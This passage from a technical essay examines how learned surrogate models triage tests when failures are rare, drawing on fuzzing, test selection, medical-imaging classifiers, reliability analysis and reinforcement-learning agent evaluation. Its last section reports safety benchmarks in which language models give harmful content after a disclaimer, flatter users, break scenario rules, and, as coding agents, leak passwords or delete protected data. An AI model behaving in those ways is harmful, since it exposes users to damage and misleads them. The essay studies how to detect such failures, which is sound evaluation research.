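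The replay can't show the loss of bugs that would have been triggered by descendants of a skipped input. AFLGo keeps inputs that reach new code and mutates them, so an input that never reaches the suspect code may still be the ancestor of one that triggers the bug. In real use, a filter that skips the ancestor also prevents its descendants from being generated, but the replay still includes them because AFLGo had generated the whole sequence before FuzzGuard was attached.

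Other researchers have had trouble checking the results. Zong and colleagues announced a public release of FuzzGuard, but *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers* (Kim, Choi et al., 2024) lists it as having no public code. Its survey of 14 papers on directed fuzzing also found no repeated runs and no statistical test for FuzzGuard. Two other groups wanted to include FuzzGuard in their comparisons, but one could not reproduce its experiments and the other found that it didn't work on their hardware.

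A filter with a 14% chance of discarding a triggering input could still be worth using in a fuzzer, because the fuzzer keeps generating inputs and may soon produce another that triggers the same bug. Suppose such inputs turn up at a steady rate and the filter discards 14% of them at random. If the filter makes fuzzing four times as fast, the fuzzer will still find the bug about 3.4 times as fast. But if the losses aren't random and the filter rejects every input that triggers the bug, the fuzzer will never find it. The calculation also doesn't apply to a fixed list of tests in which only one exposes the failure, because if the filter discards that test, no other test will reveal the failure.

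### Pruning by proof

*BEACON* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses proof instead of prediction. Before fuzzing starts, it analyses the program's source code backwards from the target to find which values each variable must have for a run to reach the target. It then adds checks that stop a run as soon as a variable has a value that makes the target unreachable.

Suppose the target code runs only if w is greater than 10. Earlier in the program, one branch subtracts 15 from w and the other replaces w with 15 − w. The first branch can lead to the target only if w starts above 25, and the second only if w starts below 5. If w starts anywhere from 5 to 25, neither branch can lead to the target, so BEACON stops the run immediately. This saves a lot of time when the program would otherwise do slow processing before the final check.

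Large programs have too many paths for BEACON to keep a separate range for each one, so it keeps up to five at each point in the code and merges the rest. If it merged "below 5" with "above 25" in the example, the result would be "any value", and the check would never stop a run. This imprecision makes BEACON run inputs that it could have stopped, but never makes it stop an input that would have reached the target, whereas a learned filter can make both mistakes.

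Huang and colleagues tested BEACON on 51 vulnerabilities in 14 programs, with ten runs of up to 120 hours for each. It stopped 82.9% of executions early and triggered the bugs 11.5 times as fast as AFLGo on average. It triggered all 51, while AFLGo failed to trigger 34 of them within the time limit. These figures aren't directly comparable with FuzzGuard's, because most of the vulnerabilities are different and BEACON has to start every execution before it can stop it. They do show that a filter can save a lot of work without risking misses if the tester has source code that a tool can analyse. A language model has no branch conditions that a tool could trace back from a harmful answer, so its testers have to rely on prediction.

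*LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, 2025) found that BEACON's advantage disappears against LibAFL, a modern fuzzer that doesn't aim at any particular target. With 16 runs of 24 hours per bug, BEACON did better on one bug and significantly worse on four, even excluding the time it needed to analyse and build each program. That preparation took 11 hours for a PDF library and at least 35 for the encryption library OpenSSL, compared with about a minute and 14 seconds for LibAFL.

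The difference comes from how long each run takes. LibAFL can quickly test one input after another inside a single process. Stopping a run halfway would leave that process in an unpredictable state, so BEACON needs a fresh copy of the process for every input, which takes more time than the early stops save. FuzzGuard would avoid this problem because it decides before a run starts, but its predictions would have to save time on much shorter runs.

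### Choosing tests for a code change

Large software companies already use learned filters on their own test suites, a practice called predictive test selection. Running every test after each change to a big codebase takes too long, so a model trained on earlier changes and their test results picks the tests that seem most likely to fail. Facebook's system, in production by 2018, halved the infrastructure cost of testing code changes while still reporting more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes.

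The filter catches a higher percentage of faulty changes than of failing tests because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one reported failure is enough to expose it. Suppose the filter has a 95% chance of catching each failing test, independently of the others. A change that breaks one test then gets through 5% of the time, one that breaks two gets through 0.25% of the time, and one that breaks three gets through about 0.01% of the time. On these assumptions, Facebook could catch 99.9% of faulty changes only if no more than 2% of them broke just one test.

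Microsoft's figure also counts changes. In *Data-driven test selection at scale*, Bhagwan, Guptha and colleagues report that their model catches more than 99% of buggy pull requests (proposed code changes). This is the right measure for programmers, because one failing test is enough to show that something is wrong. But if only one test exposes a problem, the relevant figure is the share of individual failures caught. Facebook's 95% means that its filter could miss up to one in twenty of those failures.

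Even large software projects may provide few failures to train on. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) reports only 613 test failures in 90 days of results from a BMW project with about 6,000 tests. Many recorded failures are also flaky, meaning that the same test can pass or fail on the same code. Jungwirth and colleagues checked 1,065 failures in JabRef, an open-source reference manager, and found that more than 90% were flaky. Software testers usually treat flaky failures as noise and try to remove them from the training data. Doing this in safety evaluations of a language model would be a mistake, because a harmful answer in one run out of twenty is a real failure.

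A test's past failure rate is a useful predictor, but as Jungwirth and colleagues point out, it can't identify a test that is about to fail for the first time. They instead trained a model without any failure data. It learns which tests programmers edited in the same commit as a given piece of code, on the theory that these tests are relevant to that code. They then used the model to order the tests. It scored 0.88 on a measure of how early the failing tests come, meaning that the tests revealed a fault about 12% of the way through the list on average. That was nearly as good as models trained on real failures.

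Like FuzzGuard, this method learns from an event more common than failure, but the event is less closely tied to failure than FuzzGuard's. An input has to reach the suspect code to trigger the bug, whereas a test can fail even if nobody has ever edited it together with the code that broke it.

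## Why do a surrogate's errors fall on rare failures?

A surrogate's misses tend to cluster among rare failures that differ from those in its training data. All of FuzzGuard's misses, for instance, came from four of the 45 vulnerabilities.

Suppose a tester has 100,000 tests, of which 100 would fail. The failures fall into two failure modes, or groups that share a cause. The surrogate flags 95% of the failures in the first mode, which is well represented in its training data, but only 10% of those in the second, which barely appears there. It also wrongly flags 2% of the passing tests.

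| | Tests | Flagged and executed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar failures | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Passing tests | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,076 | 97,924 |

The surrogate catches 78 of the 100 failures, lets the tester skip 97.9% of the tests and is 98% accurate. But 18 of its 22 misses (82%) are unfamiliar failures, which make up only 20% of all failures. Overall measures don't show how much worse it does on the unfamiliar mode. If the surrogate gives only two scores, high and low, its overall AUROC is 0.88. Against the same passing tests, its AUROC is about 0.97 for the familiar mode and 0.54 for the unfamiliar one, which is barely better than guessing.

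These numbers are invented, but real classifiers can behave similarly. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures in X-rays. Fractures through the neck of the thigh bone made up 13% of the total, but the model detected only 91.1% of them, so they accounted for about seven of its 12 misses.

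### Too few failures to learn from

Always predicting "pass" would again be more accurate than the surrogate, at 99.9%, with 100 errors instead of 2,020 (1,998 false alarms and 22 misses). Training that only minimises the number of errors will therefore favour the rule that finds nothing. The surrogate comes out ahead only if each miss counts as much as w false alarms, where

1,998 + 22w < 100w, so w > 25.6.

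Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, explain the problem by writing the average error as p times the error on failing tests plus (1 − p) times the error on passing tests, where p is the share of tests that fail. If p is 0.001, even a very large error on failing tests hardly changes the average.

The usual remedy is to give failures more weight in training, as MTFuzz did for rarely covered edges. This makes errors on failures count more, but it adds no information about failures. Aghbalou and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the weighted surrogate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√(np), where n is the number of training examples and p is the fraction that are failures. In a balanced problem, it shrinks as 1/√n. For 100,000 examples with 100 failures, the first expression gives 0.1 and the second 0.003. If the surrogate has to learn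 the unfamiliar mode separately, only 20 examples count, and the figure rises to 0.22. The bound leaves out constants, so these numbers are meaningful only relative to each other. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a simpler type of model, whose precision depends on the number of rare events rather than the total number of observations. Running more tests that pass therefore helps little.

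### Narrow failures and smooth models

A smooth model is least accurate close to a jump in the system's behaviour, as the S-shaped curve was near the branch in the NEUZZ example. When the failing inputs occupy a small region, the whole region is close to a jump, so these errors do more harm.

In a system with one input, x, a surrogate might score each value of x by the share of inputs within 10 units on either side that fail. If the system fails for every x from 100 to 140, the score is 1 in the middle of that range and 0.5 at its ends, so a cut-off of 0.5 catches every failure. If the system fails only from 100 to 101, the score never rises above 0.05, and the surrogate misses every failure. At this cut-off, it misses any isolated failing region less than 10 units wide. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 would catch the narrow region but also flag 18 units of passing inputs around it.

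With more data, a surrogate can average over a shorter distance, but it will find the narrow region only if some of the data falls inside it. The zero-width image is an extreme case because only one value of the width field causes the crash, while thousands of nearby values don't.

### Failures unlike any in the training data

A tester has to train the surrogate on only some of the 100,000 tests, because running them all would leave nothing to triage. If they run 10,000 at random, they can expect about eight familiar failures and two unfamiliar ones, with a 12% chance of finding no unfamiliar failures. For a failure mode with only five failures in the 100,000 tests, the chance of finding none of them is 59%.

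A surrogate usually has no output for "unfamiliar". Nearly all of its training examples passed, so a test with no features it associates with failure will get a failure score close to zero. The score may be even lower if the test resembles a group that always passed. Weighting the training examples can't help with a failure mode that has none, although a tester might find some by running weaker versions of the same system.

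A mode can also be present in the data and still have little effect on the model, because another mode offers an easier clue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this in a model that detects collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test X-rays already had one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain, and 0.77 for those without, which are untreated and can be fatal.

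*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes a way to reduce errors on neglected groups. The method sorts examples into clusters, treats each cluster as a possible hidden group and trains a new model to do as well as possible on the cluster where it performs worst. This can improve predictions for a failure mode that is in the data, but not for one that is missing from it.

### Skipped tests have no outcomes

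Once triage begins, the surrogate's scores determine which new training data the tester gets. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a judge finds out whether a defendant will return to court only by releasing them. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if they include only patients whom doctors selected for a definitive test.

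In the worked example, the surrogate flagged all 78 failures that the tester found, so recall calculated from only the executed tests would be 100% instead of 78%.

Retraining on the executed tests doesn't correct the misses, because none of those tests is one that the surrogate wrongly cleared. Of the 2,076 new results, 1,998 are false alarms, and each one lowers the scores of similar tests. Adding the skipped tests to the training data as passes would be even worse, because 18 of the 20 unfamiliar failures would be mislabeled. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a procedure that treats predictions as measurements can be certain to reach a wrong conclusion without running any experiments.

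*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a small example to show how far retraining can go wrong. Translated into testing terms, the example has two kinds of test, A and B, and every test fails. Kind A makes up 10% of the tests and kind B 90%. The surrogate has one adjustable weight, θ, which can't be negative. It scores A as θ and B as −θ, and the tester runs only tests that score zero or more.

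If θ starts above zero, the tester runs only A and sees every test fail. Retraining then raises θ to its maximum, which gives B the lowest possible score, even though B makes up 90% of the tests and every B test fails too. With results for both kinds, retraining would have set θ to zero. Separate weights for A and B would keep retraining on A from lowering B's score, but the surrogate would still have no data that could raise it.

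Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) show in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that outcomes collected under a fixed cut-off aren't enough to correct a faulty predictor. They recommend making some choices at random, so that no group of cases goes unobserved. The random choices have to include tests with low scores. Randomising only among candidates above the cut-off leaves the rest with no chance of execution, as *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) points out in discussing AI agents that score possible actions before taking them.

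Failures that users report can also help, because they reach the tester whatever the surrogate predicted. But they may not be enough. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) studied systems that send police back to wherever earlier patrols found crime, and found that crime reports from residents weaken this feedback loop but can't remove it on their own. User reports also arrive only after a failure has happened, which is too late if the failure is dangerous.

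### Repairs remove the failures that the surrogate can predict

Developers usually repair the failures they find, which changes the mix of failures that remain. Suppose they use the 76 familiar failures in the example to find and remove their cause, which also fixes the four familiar failures that the surrogate missed. They patch the two unfamiliar failures individually, without finding what caused them.

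The system now fails 18 of the original tests, down from 100, but all 18 are among the skipped tests. If the tester triages the same tests again with the same surrogate, they will find no failures, down from 78 the first time.

After the repairs, a fresh set of 100,000 tests would contain about 20 unfamiliar failures, and the surrogate would flag about two of them. Its recall would fall from 78% to 10% even though the surrogate hasn't changed, so a recall figure from before the repairs no longer applies.

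Repairs don't always have this effect. Developers who study one of the two unfamiliar failures might recognise the common cause and fix all 20, so the surrogate would need to flag only one of them. If it had a 10% chance of flagging each failure, independently of the others, it would flag at least one 88% of the time. But failures in the same mode tend to resemble each other, so the surrogate is more likely to miss all 20 than this calculation suggests.

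### Small errors can give a wrong failure rate

Engineers who estimate how often a structure will fail have a similar problem, because each simulation is slow and failures are rare. They often measure a safety margin, g, instead of recording only a pass or a fail. The structure fails when g is below zero, and the surrogate predicts g.

*Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) shows that a surrogate can be almost perfectly accurate and still give a badly wrong failure probability. In its simplest example, an input fails when g is below zero, and g is exactly zero for every input, so nothing fails. A surrogate that predicts −0.001 everywhere is off by only 0.001, but it gives a failure probability of 100%.

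In another of Li and Xiu's examples, g jumps from −1 for negative inputs to 0 for positive ones. The inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so half of them fail. Li and Xiu fit a polynomial, which is a smooth curve, to this step. Adding terms brings the curve's average error arbitrarily close to zero, but on the passing side the curve still wiggles slightly above and below zero. It is below zero for about half of the passing inputs, so the estimated failure probability stays near 75%.

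Both examples are contrived, since g lies exactly on the boundary for a large share of inputs. A milder version of the problem arises whenever many tests pass or fail narrowly, because a surrogate can mispredict an outcome if its error is larger than the margin. Suppose 0.1% of tests fail, half of them by less than the surrogate's error, and another 0.45% pass by less than that error. The estimated failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.55%, even though the surrogate predicts the other 99.5% of tests correctly.

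Choosing by score can also select for rare errors. Suppose a developer uses a surrogate to pick the safest of 1,000 designs, and the surrogate greatly overrates one design in 1,000 on average. If the developer checked its score for a random design, the score would be reliable 99.9% of the time. But if an overrated design always gets the top score, the developer will pick one whenever the 1,000 designs include one, which happens 63% of the time. Ma and Zhao prove that errors that are rare in a random sample can become common among the options chosen this way.

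### Executing the tests near the boundary

Li and Xiu's remedy is to run the real system when the predicted margin is close to zero and to trust the surrogate otherwise. Their hybrid method has four steps:

1. Build a surrogate that predicts the margin. Call its prediction ĝ.
2. Choose a threshold γ, which sets the width of a band around zero.
3. Draw a large random sample of tests and calculate ĝ for each one.
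4. Execute every test for which ĝ is between −γ and γ. Count the others as failures if ĝ is below −γ and as passes if it is above γ.

The estimated failure probability is the share of the sample that failed or that the method counted as failures. Outside the band, an outcome can be wrong only if the surrogate's error is larger than γ. If the surrogate's root-mean-square error is e, at most e²/γ² of all tests can have an error that large. To keep the error in the failure probability below ε, apart from sampling noise, it is therefore enough to choose a γ larger than

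e / √ε.

This works for a crude surrogate as well as a good one, but a crude surrogate needs a wider band and so more executions.

The guarantee requires a wider band when failures are rarer. To estimate a failure probability of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, ε has to be 0.0001, so the band must extend 100 times the surrogate's root-mean-square error on each side of zero. For a failure probability of one in a million, it must extend about 3,200 times that error. These are worst-case figures, and a narrower band will often be enough. But the tester may not be able to tell when it is, because, as Li and Xiu acknowledge, people rarely know how accurate their surrogate is.

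They therefore propose a second version that needs no threshold. It executes tests in batches, starting with those whose predicted margins are closest to zero, and stops when a batch leaves the estimate unchanged. In one experiment, a quantity grew or shrank at a random rate, and a test failed if the quantity dropped below half its starting value. Of a million samples, 0.36% failed. With the most accurate surrogates, 200 or 300 executions gave exactly the same answer as executing all one million. With a cruder surrogate, the method stopped after 1,000 executions because one batch had left the estimate unchanged, even though the surrogate was still wrong about tests farther from its predicted boundary. The resulting error was 0.25 percentage points, about 70% of the true failure probability.

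Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) note in *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* that the original method depends on a surrogate that fits well everywhere, because otherwise the band is too wide to save many executions. They add local surrogates inside the band to reduce executions there, but the band's location still depends on surrogate predictions.

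### When the surrogate is wrong far from the boundary

The hybrid method can't find a failure if the surrogate predicts that the test will pass by a wide margin. In the worked example, running the tests just below the cut-off might recover some of the four familiar misses. The unfamiliar misses probably have scores like those of ordinary passing tests, so the tester would have to run a large share of the skipped tests to find them.

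Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, measured how much damage such errors do. A Kriging surrogate gives an uncertainty with each predicted margin. In each round, the methods Yeh compared chose new tests near the predicted boundary, where the surrogate was unsure whether the system would fail, then executed them and updated the surrogate. The test problems had several failure modes with known probabilities. Yeh called a mode unlearned if the surrogate put its probability at less than half or more than twice the true value.

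In the 1,462 runs where the surrogate learned every failure mode, the typical estimate was within about 1% of the true failure probability. In all 198 runs with an unlearned mode, the estimate was too low, because that mode's share was missing from the total and overestimates of the other modes never made up for it. One estimate was 6% of the true value, and four were zero.

The rule for accepting an estimate also relied on the surrogate. It used the surrogate's uncertainties to calculate the likely error and accepted the estimate if that was 2% or less. The rule accepted 487 runs, but 17 of them had an unlearned mode, and their estimates were 11% to 62% too low. It rejected the other 181 runs with an unlearned mode, so it provided some protection, but the calculated errors didn't distinguish the 17 bad estimates from the other 470. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert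 consistency* (2018) gives a general reason for caution. In regions with no outcomes, a model can only extrapolate, and nobody can check whether its confidence there is justified.

A more effective search can even make the estimate worse. On a model of a 23-bar truss, Yeh found that some search methods were very good at finding the test their selection formula ranked highest, which was usually close to the most likely failure. These methods ran clusters of similar tests and missed failures elsewhere. The worst of them typically estimated the failure probability at 31% of its true value. A simpler method, which chose from a random pool of candidates, spread its tests more widely, and its estimate was typically within about 1% of the true value. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the pattern didn't hold on every problem.

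Yeh could identify unlearned modes only because the test problems were built with known modes, so we can't tell from the results how often surrogates miss modes in real systems. As a precaution, *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) spreads some executions over the whole input space, and describes its sampling as dense enough not to miss any failure region. But if the method can execute only a limited number of tests, a narrow failure region can still lie between them.

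### When rare failures are easy to predict

A rare failure can be easy to predict if the safety margin changes smoothly with the input, because passing tests then carry information about failing ones. For example, a simulated car might stop 9 metres short of an obstacle at 40 km/h, 6 metres short at 50 and 3 metres short at 60. A surrogate trained on these results could predict a collision at around 70 km/h without any example of a collision. It could do this only if the tester had recorded the distances, because a pass/fail record would show the same result for all three tests. Smoothness also explains why a few hundred executions were enough in Li and Xiu's experiment with the growing or shrinking quantity.

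A rare type of failure can also have unusually clear signs. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model's AUROC was 0.98 for them and 0.91 for abnormal cases overall. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, but the AUROC for it was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of its cases were originally labeled abnormal.

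Finally, a rare failure may share its cause with common ones. Suppose the 80 familiar failures in the worked example are JPEG images, the 20 unfamiliar ones are in a rarely used format, and all 100 crash the program because they declare too many colours. A surrogate that uses the number of colours could flag both groups. If it relies instead on a clue found only in JPEG files, it will miss the other 20, and its results on the JPEG files alone won't show which clue it is using.

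## Can a predictor learn rare failures from weaker versions of the same system?

A surrogate needs examples of failure, but a reliable system provides very few. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind took their examples from earlier, worse versions of the system under test. They tested simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error.

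One agent controls a human-like body and has to stay standing. Each run, or episode, starts in a different standing pose, and the agent fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. After training on almost 300,000 episodes, the typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. The other agent drives a car around a track whose shape changes each episode. It fails if it hits a wall, which happened about once in 1,000 episodes.

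A tester who ran the finished humanoid from 300,000 random poses, slightly more than in all of its training, could expect fewer than three falls, which is far too few to train a surrogate. The tester would also have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

But the agent fell often while it was learning, and the training logs recorded the starting pose and outcome of each episode. Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on these logs, so they didn't need any extra executions. The predictor takes as input the starting conditions, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions. The noise makes the agent try new movements and fall more often.

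They kept only the last 200,000 humanoid episodes and the last 150,000 driving episodes from training. An untrained agent falls from almost any pose, so its falls don't help much in identifying which poses are difficult.

### Why the predictor can be wrong about the failure rate

Uesato and colleagues explain the method with a simplified case in which the failure probability is a product of two factors:

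f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here x is the starting pose and θ is the version of the agent. The first factor, g, measures how difficult the pose is, and the second, h, measures how failure-prone the version is.

Suppose an early version falls from pose A half the time and from pose B once in 200 attempts. The finished version is 1,000 times as reliable, so it falls from A once in 2,000 attempts and from B once in 200,000. Pose A is 100 times as risky as pose B for both versions. If learning g takes a fixed number of failures, the predictor needs a thousandth as many episodes from the early version as from the finished one.

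The second factor is still hard to learn for the finished version, because it almost never falls. But an error in h multiplies every score by the same number, and only the scores' relative sizes matter. If the predictor overestimates the danger of both poses by a factor of 50, A still ranks above B, and the tester will still run A first.

Real failure probabilities don't factorise exactly, and for a very weak agent they can't, because no probability can exceed 1. If an agent falls every time from A and nine times in ten from B, its record shows little of the difference between A and B.

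### Searching for a failure

Uesato and colleagues draw a batch of random starting conditions, score them all with the predictor and run only the one with the highest predicted risk of failure. If the agent passes, they draw a new batch. Running the riskiest starting condition over and over would find a failure fastest if the predictor were perfect, but a real predictor may be wrong about that condition, and the tester would then repeat a harmless test forever. They used batches of 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid.

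They tested five agents of each kind. The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed to find a failure in the median agent.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying failures from training | No failures found | 10,000 |
| Predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction, predictor against random testing | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The saving in time is smaller because the predictor also takes time to train and run. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours to find a failure, while the guided search took six minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor. Including training, the search was 61 times as fast for the humanoid and 27 times as fast for driving.

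Replaying old failures means rerunning the agent from the poses that made it fall during training, starting with the most recent. This did better than random testing for the typical humanoid but found no failures for one of the five, because that agent had learned to handle every pose on the list. The predictor did about 300 times better than replay, so it must have learned something about difficult poses in general.

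Ma and Zhao proved that choosing tests by score can favour those the surrogate overrates, but that doesn't seem to have been a serious problem here. Batches ten times as large select more strongly for high scores, yet with them the search needed 1.7 times fewer episodes for driving and 2.4 times fewer for the humanoid.

### Estimating the failure rate

The same predictor can guide importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability that starting condition x comes up in normal use, and f(x) its failure probability. The overall failure rate is

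p = Σ P(x) f(x).

Now suppose the tester draws starting conditions with different probabilities, Q(x), and counts each failure as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. If Q makes a test ten times as likely as it would normally be, a failure on it counts as a tenth. The average count per execution is

Σ Q(x) · f(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = p.

Q cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, as long as every test that could fail has some chance of being drawn.

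The choice of Q does affect how much the estimate varies by chance. The variance of one execution's count is the average of its square minus p², and the average square is

Σ Q(x) · f(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))² = Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x).

Since the Q(x) add up to 1, this sum is at least (Σ P(x)√f(x))² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It reaches that minimum when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), so the best plan oversamples each test in proportion to the square root of its failure probability.

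Oversampling by the failure probability itself is no better than random testing if every test has some chance of failing. Setting Q(x) = P(x)f(x)/p makes the sum equal to p, the same as in random testing, where Q = P. This plan runs the safer tests so seldom that a failure on one of them gets a very large weight. Oversampling by the square root is a compromise between random testing and this plan.

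Suppose 1% of poses are awkward and cause a fall once in 100 attempts, while the other 99% are ordinary and cause a fall once in a million.

| | Awkward poses | Ordinary poses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal use, P | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Failure probability, f | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| P√f | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| Share of executions, Q | 50% | 50% |
| What one fall counts as, P/Q | 0.02 | 2 |

The true failure rate is 0.0101%. In 10,000 executions, the tester can expect about 50 falls from awkward poses. Together they count as one fall, which gives an estimate of 1/10,000, or 0.01%, with a typical error of about a fifth. In 10,000 random executions, the tester would expect one fall and see none 36% of the time. Random testing would need about 26 times as many executions to be equally precise.

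Uesato and colleagues sample this way by drawing a random starting condition and accepting it with a probability equal to the square root of its score. If they reject it, they draw another without running the agent. Multiplying every score by the same number changes how often they reject but doesn't change Q, so here too only the scores' relative sizes matter.

To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, the guided method needed 750 driving episodes and random testing needed 11,000, about 14 times as many. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000, a ratio of 34. The true rates came from millions of random episodes. The gains are much smaller than in the search for a single failure because a good estimate has to include every important group of failures in the right proportion.

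Even so, the estimates were good enough to compare versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Random testing produced no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank them against each other. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### What happens if the predictor overlooks a group of failures?

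Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor led them to all the ways the agents could fail. If it had scored some dangerous poses far too low, the occasional fall from one of them would have carried a very large weight, and the estimates would have varied widely. They didn't, which is good evidence that the predictor didn't overlook most of the failures. But an estimate can be within a factor of three of the truth while leaving out up to two-thirds of them. The guided method also did better than random testing at other tolerances, but a failure mode behind 1% of failures could be missing from the estimate without anyone noticing.

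They also warn that if the predictor underestimates the failure rate in some region, a limited number of runs will often give too low an overall rate. Suppose 0.1% of poses in the example cause a fall one time in ten, but the predictor scores them as ordinary. The true failure rate is then 0.0201%, about twice what it was. Only about five of the 10,000 guided executions will start from one of these poses, and 60% of the time none of the five will end in a fall. The tester then reports about 0.01%, half the true rate. In the other cases, a single fall raises the estimate to about 0.03%, so the estimate is right on average but usually too low. Random testing is more likely to discover the overlooked group, because 10,000 random executions have a 63% chance of including a fall from it, compared with 40% for the guided ones.

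The predictor's training reduces this danger in two ways. Because it learns from weaker agents, it usually overestimates failure probabilities. And for the humanoid, it handles unfamiliar poses differently from an ordinary classifier. It finds the 32 most similar poses in the logs, gives each a weight that shrinks with distance, and calculates

score = (b + weight of the poses that led to a fall) / (2b + total weight),

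where b is a small number that it learns in training. If nothing in the logs is similar, all the weights are close to zero and the score is about one half. That is a very high score for an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, so the tester will run unfamiliar poses often. An ordinary classifier would tend to score them near zero. This doesn't help if a dangerous pose closely resembles safe ones.

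Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones as a safeguard. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses their estimate, and otherwise the guided one. At worst, this takes twice as many executions as random testing alone. But it protects more against wasted effort than against overlooked failures, because the tester relies on the guided estimate when random testing has found too few failures to check it. Random tests still set an upper limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, 15,000 tests without a failure would put the rate below one in 5,000, but that limit is 22 times the humanoid's actual rate.

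### Do weaker agents fail in related ways?

The method assumes that the finished agent's failures resemble those of its earlier versions, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it won't work if they look nothing alike. Their large speedups show that many failures were related in the two simulations they tried. These were favourable cases because each agent's task and body stayed the same throughout training and only its skill changed. Even there, reliability didn't improve steadily, and the last version of the humanoid wasn't the most reliable.

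Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tried the same kind of search on a parking car, a walking humanoid and a car driving on a track. Their predictor used only the starting conditions, not the stage of training. In 100 executions, the search found an average of 13 failures for the parking car, five for the driving car and one for the humanoid, while random testing found about one for each. The search helped in two cases out of three, and by much less than in the original experiments. The possible improvement was also smaller, because an agent that fails in one random test out of 100 can fail at most 100 times as often in selected tests. The logs also contained only about 200 to 270 failures for each agent after the researchers removed the earliest part of training.

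Biagiola and Tonella also trained agents in easier environments to help them overcome their earlier failures. Replaying those failures then did no better than random testing for the parking car and the humanoid, because many of the labels in the logs were out of date.

### What is a weaker version of a language model?

The closest equivalent is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. A checkpoint from before safety training may comply with almost any harmful request. Like the untrained humanoid, it fails too often to show which requests would be difficult for the finished model. Later checkpoints should be more useful, but developers rarely release them for their leading models. Most of the recent evidence instead comes from comparing released models of different sizes or generations.

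Smaller and older models don't always fail more often. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that the share of unsafe answers in Google's Gemma 3 family rose from 6.2% for the smallest model to 14.5% for the largest. The largest model tended to add an ethical disclaimer and then provide the harmful content. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the larger of Google's Gemini models was more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear) than the smaller one in generation 2.5, but slightly less so in generation 3.0. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), five of nine new models broke the rules less often than their predecessors in the same 40 scenarios, and the other four broke them more often. A tester therefore has to measure which version fails more often.

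Related models tend to make similar mistakes on ordinary tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *CritICL* (2026) found that a small and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family shared seven of their ten most common types of failure. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted each model's failures from those of the model most similar to it, with an average AUROC of 0.88. A second method averaged 0.84 but only 0.51 for one model, and it was generally less reliable for older models with little benchmark data.

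In *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on safety failures. They built 212 tasks that tempt a coding agent to do something harmful, such as leaking passwords or deleting protected data, and wrote programs to check whether the harm occurred. They ran each task four times with each of several harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The table compares two pairs of models on the combinations of task and harness where both models could complete a harmless version of the task. A model fails a combination if it did harm in at least one of the four runs.

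| | Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models failed | 388 | 176 |
| Only the older model failed | 310 | 227 |
| Only the newer model failed | 5 | 7 |
| Neither failed | 109 | 309 |
| Total | 812 | 719 |

If a tester had run the newer model only on the combinations where the older one failed, they would have skipped 14% of the combinations for Qwen and 44% for Opus, and still found 98.7% and 96.2% of the newer models' failures. If they had skipped the same shares at random, they would have found only about 86% and 56%, so the older model's results clearly help predict the newer model's failures, especially for Opus.

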